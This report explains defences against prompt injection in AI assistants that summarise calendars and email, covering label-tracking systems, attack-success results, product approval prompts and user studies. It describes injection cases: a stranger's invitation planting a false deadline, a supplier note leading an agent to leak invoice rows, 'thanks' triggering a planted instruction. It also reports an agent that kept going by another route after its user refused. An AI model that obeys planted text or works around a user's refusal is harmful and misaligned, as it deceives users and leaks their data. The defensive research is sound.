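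Endorsement makes the user's protection depend heavily on one decision. If Nadia endorses the new client's invitation, the assistant can act on several requests in it without interrupting her, but if she endorses "Lease renewal: final terms", the software stops protecting her from anything in that invitation. Approving each action separately would give her more chances to notice a problem. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users always make the right decision, and they left the design of the endorsement screen to future work.

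### Plans that last beyond one request

CaMeL, another system from 2025, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a planner turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model processes any untrusted text that the program fetches. The software records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks this against each tool's policy. Unlike FIDES, CaMeL doesn't let the planner read results and revise the plan.

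SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, extends this approach to assistants that remember earlier results. The planner writes a complete plan for each request. Before running any tool, the software follows the labels through every step, and the whole plan fails if any step would break a rule.

After a successful request, SPA saves the results with their labels. The next time the planner runs, it receives a description of each saved result, but not the contents. If Nadia asked for a summary of the week's meetings on Monday and wanted to email it on Tuesday, the planner could include the summary in the new plan without reading it. The summary would still have Monday's untrusted label, so an attacker's text wouldn't become trusted by being saved and reused later.

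SPA's label check is stricter than FIDES's. It rejects a tool call if any input is less trusted than the tool requires, so an untrusted message can block an email even when the recipient is trusted. When there was no attack, turning the check on reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The check rejected about 53% of all runs.

The check added little security in this test because the fixed plan had already stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. With the check, no attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang also created a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, where the check reduced attack success only from 0.3% to 0.2% and the completion rate fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. They acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of text that stays in memory and causes harm later. The results don't show how useful the check would be against an attacker who planned for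 that.

### When everything becomes untrusted

The most serious objection to labels is that they spread. Anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted, and joining labels never reverses this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", the point at which every piece of data has the same label and the labels are useless. Nadia's calendar reaches that point when one of its 20 events comes from a stranger.

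*Trident*, published in November 2026, ran CaMeL on a new set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed its task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it blocked a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker.

One response is to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research on identifying the part of the context that affects an answer, then generating the answer again from that part alone. If Nadia asked when she was seeing the lawyer, the software could generate the answer again using only the lawyer's event and label it trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each source affects the model's actions, or tracing that influence through the model's internal workings, but presents both as open research problems.

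Another response is to allow exceptions, such as endorsement. The same paper suggests that a verified signature could also justify a less restrictive label, although the signature, like email authentication, wouldn't show that the text is safe.

A third approach limits how much information the untrusted text can pass on. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if it finds one. FIDES can limit what the planner learns from the emails to a yes or no from the quarantined model. The software labels the answer as both untrusted and a yes-or-no value, and a rule can let the assistant act on it because a single yes or no is very unlikely to contain an injection.

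#### Trident's budget

Trident turns this idea into a budget. It divides the assistant into three models:

- The planner chooses actions but never receives raw untrusted text.
- The data model reads untrusted text but has no permissions.
- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, before any of the models reads untrusted text.

Ordinary software checks the output of all three. It also measures how much information from untrusted text reaches the planner. A choice between *k* possible answers counts as log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no counts as one bit and a choice of five topics as about 2.32. Free text counts as zero because it stays hidden in variables. A separate limit covers signals such as whether a call succeeded.

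If the planner requested a topic and a yes or no for each of the two strangers' events, it would use about 6.64 bits. Even working together, the strangers could produce at most 100 combinations of answers (10 × 10), none containing an email address or a command. In general, if the two budgets allow β and σ bits, attackers can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of actions, with the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

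The limit is less reassuring for complicated tasks. A typical run on the new tasks used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, which allows about 500,000 to 67 million sequences of answers. One bit can also do harm if it decides between a safe action and a harmful one that the rules permit. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high to have any effect, so the results below come from the hidden text, the rules and the user's approvals.

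The table shows how often each system completed the user's task during an attack and how often the attack succeeded. The attack figures assume a careless user who approves every request.

| System | GPT-4.1: tasks | GPT-4.1: attacks | Sonnet 4.5: tasks | Sonnet 4.5: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
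| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

Trident and FIDES with approvals completed far more of these tasks than the stricter systems, but a careless user could approve an attack. No attack succeeded against either system if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals did better than Trident, but its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs. After that, only the user's judgement could stop the attacker from using the tool. In Trident, an approved action still has to pass fixed rules written by an administrator.

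Trident is also expensive: each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an agent with no defence. And it doesn't stop attacks that cause no tool call. The researchers give a misleading summary as an example, so Nadia could use Trident and still read that "final terms" for her lease were due on Tuesday.

### Use in products

The Trident researchers ran a released version of FIDES on Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. A company can therefore already use the design in its own calendar assistant, but this doesn't mean that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses it.

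Some products have narrower restrictions based on the same principle. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit the websites that a browser agent can read or change, according to Zhou and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can run tools that only read data but asks before using others. Google has described rules for which tools Gemini may use in sequence. These restrictions work even if the model follows an injected instruction, and they don't require the software to track which text came from a stranger.

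It is unclear whether the calendar features of Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude use integrity labels. Users can't find out by asking for a summary, because an assistant with labels and one without them could give the same summary.

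## Showing sources and asking the user before acting

Rules on tool calls can stop an unwanted email, but Nadia could still believe a false deadline in her summary, depending partly on how the assistant presents it.

### What a good answer looks like

Suppose Nadia's assistant leaves out strangers' events by default, and she has asked it to include the one about her lease. A good answer for her week might look like this:

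| Group | When | Event | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues (14) | Mon 10:00 | Budget review | Samir, Finance |
| | Wed 14:00 | Planning session for the new office | Helen, Property |
| | Mon to Fri | 12 other internal meetings | Select to see each one |
| Outsiders you know (4) | Tue 15:00 | Insurance review | Your broker |
| | Wed 10:00 | Building maintenance | Your landlord |
| | Thu 10:00 | Advice on leases | Your lawyer |
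| | Fri 12:30 | Lunch | A former colleague |
| Unknown senders (2) | Tue 11:00 | Titled "Lease renewal: final terms". The organiser writes that a new rent applies from 1 January and asks for a reply by noon on Tuesday. One link, disabled. | terms@lease-desk.example |
| | Thu 15:00 | Text left out | hello@demo-team.example |

*20 events found. The assistant read 19 and left out one from an unknown sender.*

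Each line would also link to the event in Nadia's calendar.

The answer lists strangers' meetings in a separate group because a stranger's lease meeting would seem related to the landlord's and the lawyer's meetings if it appeared between them. It identifies strangers by email address instead of display name, since an attacker can enter the landlord's name as the display name.

The line about the lease should also attribute the claim, as in "the organiser writes that a new rent applies from 1 January", so that the summary is accurate even if the claim is false. The same wording would suit the landlord's descriptions, because although Nadia knows the landlord, she is negotiating with them.

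The software disables the stranger's link because it could lead to a phishing page or leak private data through its address. The link to the event is safer, as long as the software creates it from the calendar's own record. Nadia can see from the count at the end that something is missing.

### Why the software has to write the labels

A model that has read the lease invitation might describe its organiser as "your landlord" because the invitation contained an instruction to do so. It could also omit the source, as Copilot could in the EchoLeak attack. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the time, organiser, group and link from the event's separate fields.

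A quarantined model can then write the description of each stranger's event. The software displays that description as plain text, so the text can't create a working link or an extra row. The code then checks that every event it fetched is either in the table or in the count of omissions. A forged organiser could still put an event in the wrong group.

Citations that the model writes itself give less protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish evidence that supports a claim from information that influenced it. Suppose the lease invitation made the model list the lawyer's meeting on Friday. The model might still cite the lawyer's event, which gives the correct day, and Nadia would find the error only if she opened it. The citation would not show that a stranger's text had caused the error.

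### What current assistants show

According to Google's guide for administrators, Gemini displays the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons" when it leaves suspicious emails or documents out of a summary. If all the emails or documents are suspicious, it displays "A security risk was identified and blocked" instead. Gemini may also not respond at all, according to Google's advice to users.

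As worded, neither notice gives the number of missing items or their senders. If Gemini excluded the lease invitation, Nadia wouldn't know whether one event was missing or five. The notices also depend on Gemini detecting a threat, so an invitation that contains only a plausible lie may not trigger a notice.

Microsoft has considered something closer to the sample answer. *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) reported plans to label external emails and let users see which ones a company's policy had excluded. (XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for a cross-prompt injection attack.) But when Office 365 IT Pros tested Copilot's newer block on external email in July 2026, Copilot couldn't find a message that was still in the inbox. The block also applies to emails that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so a user who asks the same question before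 and after the change can get different answers.

Claude's answers cite the emails, calendar events and documents it used, with links to the originals when available, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Nadia can use these links to check a line of her summary against the original. No major assistant seems to group the meetings in a calendar summary by whether the user knows the organiser.

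The products have more to offer when the assistant wants to act:

- Microsoft requires human approval for Copilot actions that could change content or send it out. In Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, the user sees the full text of an email before it goes, as Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* explains. Prompts for medium-risk and high-risk actions also show a risk level.
- ChatGPT users can choose how often it asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every read or change to allowing all actions, although the last is available only for some apps and accounts. The approval card describes the app and the proposed action.
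- Claude asks before each action by default. In Auto mode it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

The companies' descriptions of these prompts don't mention showing which email or event led to the action. Cowork also lets the user skip the prompt for similar actions for the rest of the conversation. If Nadia chose this after emailing her manager, and the assistant then read a stranger's invitation containing injected instructions, it might follow them and send an email without asking her.

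### What a confirmation prompt should contain

A request for a summary shouldn't lead to any approval prompts, because reading events and writing an answer changes nothing. If Nadia's assistant asks to send an email while preparing her summary, that prompt is a warning. She is more likely to miss it if the assistant also asks before every read, as ChatGPT does on its strictest setting.

Nadia does expect a prompt when she types "now email it to my manager". The prompt should show the recipient's full address and the exact message, but those details may not reveal an attack. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called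 report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks normal, so the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the auditor shouldn't receive.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that adds the missing history. It has four parts:

1. The user's original instruction, word for word.
2. The actual tool, file and recipient.
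3. A sentence that combines the action with its history, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."
4. Links to the recorded steps that support that sentence.

A separate monitor supplies the facts from its own record of the agent's actions, because a manipulated agent might misreport them. The software also rechecks the action if any details change after the user approves it.

When asking Nadia to approve the email, the software could repeat her request and tell her that the message draws on 19 events, including "Lease renewal: final terms" from an unknown sender. The software can't determine whether that invitation affected the message, so it should list every untrusted item the model read. This warning is useful when it lists one item, but she would probably ignore it if it listed 30.

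Even the full text of a message can hide data in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that catching this might require software that traces in detail where each part of the message came from. A simpler precaution is to remove such characters before showing or sending the message.

#### Approving actions by voice

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect review to be fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. They did not test this, but there are good reasons to believe it. Someone using a screen can look straight at the recipient's address, while a listener has to wait for it and may not notice one wrong letter. A long email takes minutes to read aloud, so the assistant may summarise it, and the user then approves the summary instead of the message.

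Casual speech is also a poor form of consent. In the attacks on Gemini by Nassi and colleagues, the word "thanks" was enough to trigger a planted instruction. A voice assistant could send the full prompt to the user's phone and wait for approval. Cowork accepts spoken requests, but its approval dialog includes a written preview.

### Whether people check sources

People rarely open the sources an AI system cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined the browsing of a panel of Google users and reports that they clicked a source cited in an AI-written overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The data are observational, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of questions that produce overviews.

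*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found somewhat more checking in a small experiment. Twelve undergraduates used nine AI systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems that gave less accurate references.

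Better citation design may help. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that expand in place to show first an excerpt from the source, then the evidence behind that excerpt. Participants used every level and wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims. With a similar design, Nadia could select a line and see the stranger's original text below it, without opening the calendar.

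All three studies concern web searches or research questions. People may be more willing to open an event in their own calendar, and no published study seems to have tested sender labels in a meeting summary. Still, if few people open sources, the summary should put the most important information in the line they are already reading. For example, more users will see "Unknown sender" beside the lease meeting than behind a link.

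### Whether people read approval prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested their prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person saw one of four designs and decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
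| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information led to fewer unsafe approvals, although people took longer to decide and rejected slightly more safe actions. It is uncertain whether the last design is better than the full log. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both designs led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

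Even with the best design, people approved nearly one unsafe action in four. They may do worse at work, where attacks are rare and they haven't been asked to spend 20 minutes concentrating on approving requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly about the trip, went beyond what the user had requested.

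People who had to decide on every action approved those seven actions 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable because the action came from the assistant and not from an attacker. For example, 30 of 34 people allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to about 32%, but the remaining approvals still include 12 from people who let the assistant read private messages.

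Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. In one group, a model handled the actions it classified as safe, so participants saw only ten prompts, and they approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. Another group set their own rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask", saw about 11 prompts and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups aren't exactly comparable because people in the second saw only the actions their rules required them to review, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

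Yan's simulation took only a few minutes, so it can't show how habits develop over months. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. Both studies concern mainly technical users, who may see far more prompts a day than Nadia does.

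### The objection that this shifts the burden to the user

Labels and prompts can make the user responsible for a problem they didn't create. Microsoft warns people who use Cowork with personal accounts that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". It asks them to monitor the results closely and holds them responsible for Copilot's actions. Yet the user didn't design the assistant and often can't see what it has read. If Nadia approves a bad email, the company can blame her for approving it.

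The usual reply is that a person is the last check, after other defences have failed. The studies support this, because even the plainest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues led people to reject 45% of unsafe actions. Suppose 100 attacks each lead to a harmful request, and Nadia would approve a quarter of them. If her approval is the only defence, 25 attacks succeed. If software blocks 95 first and she judges the other five equally well, about one succeeds.

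The same figures give little support for relying mainly on approval prompts. Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism", although Cowork also has content filters and works within the user's permissions. Hossain and colleagues found that when their monitor blocked actions automatically, without a person's involvement, the share of tests in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

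A company can also make this easier for users by asking them less often, as Kolluri and colleagues propose. The agent also has to treat a refusal as final. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another method.

Nadia would get no approval prompt for a false statement in her summary, because the assistant takes no action. The source label may be her only warning. If she reads that an unknown sender wants her to confirm a new rent by noon on Tuesday, she can easily check by calling the landlord on a number she already has.
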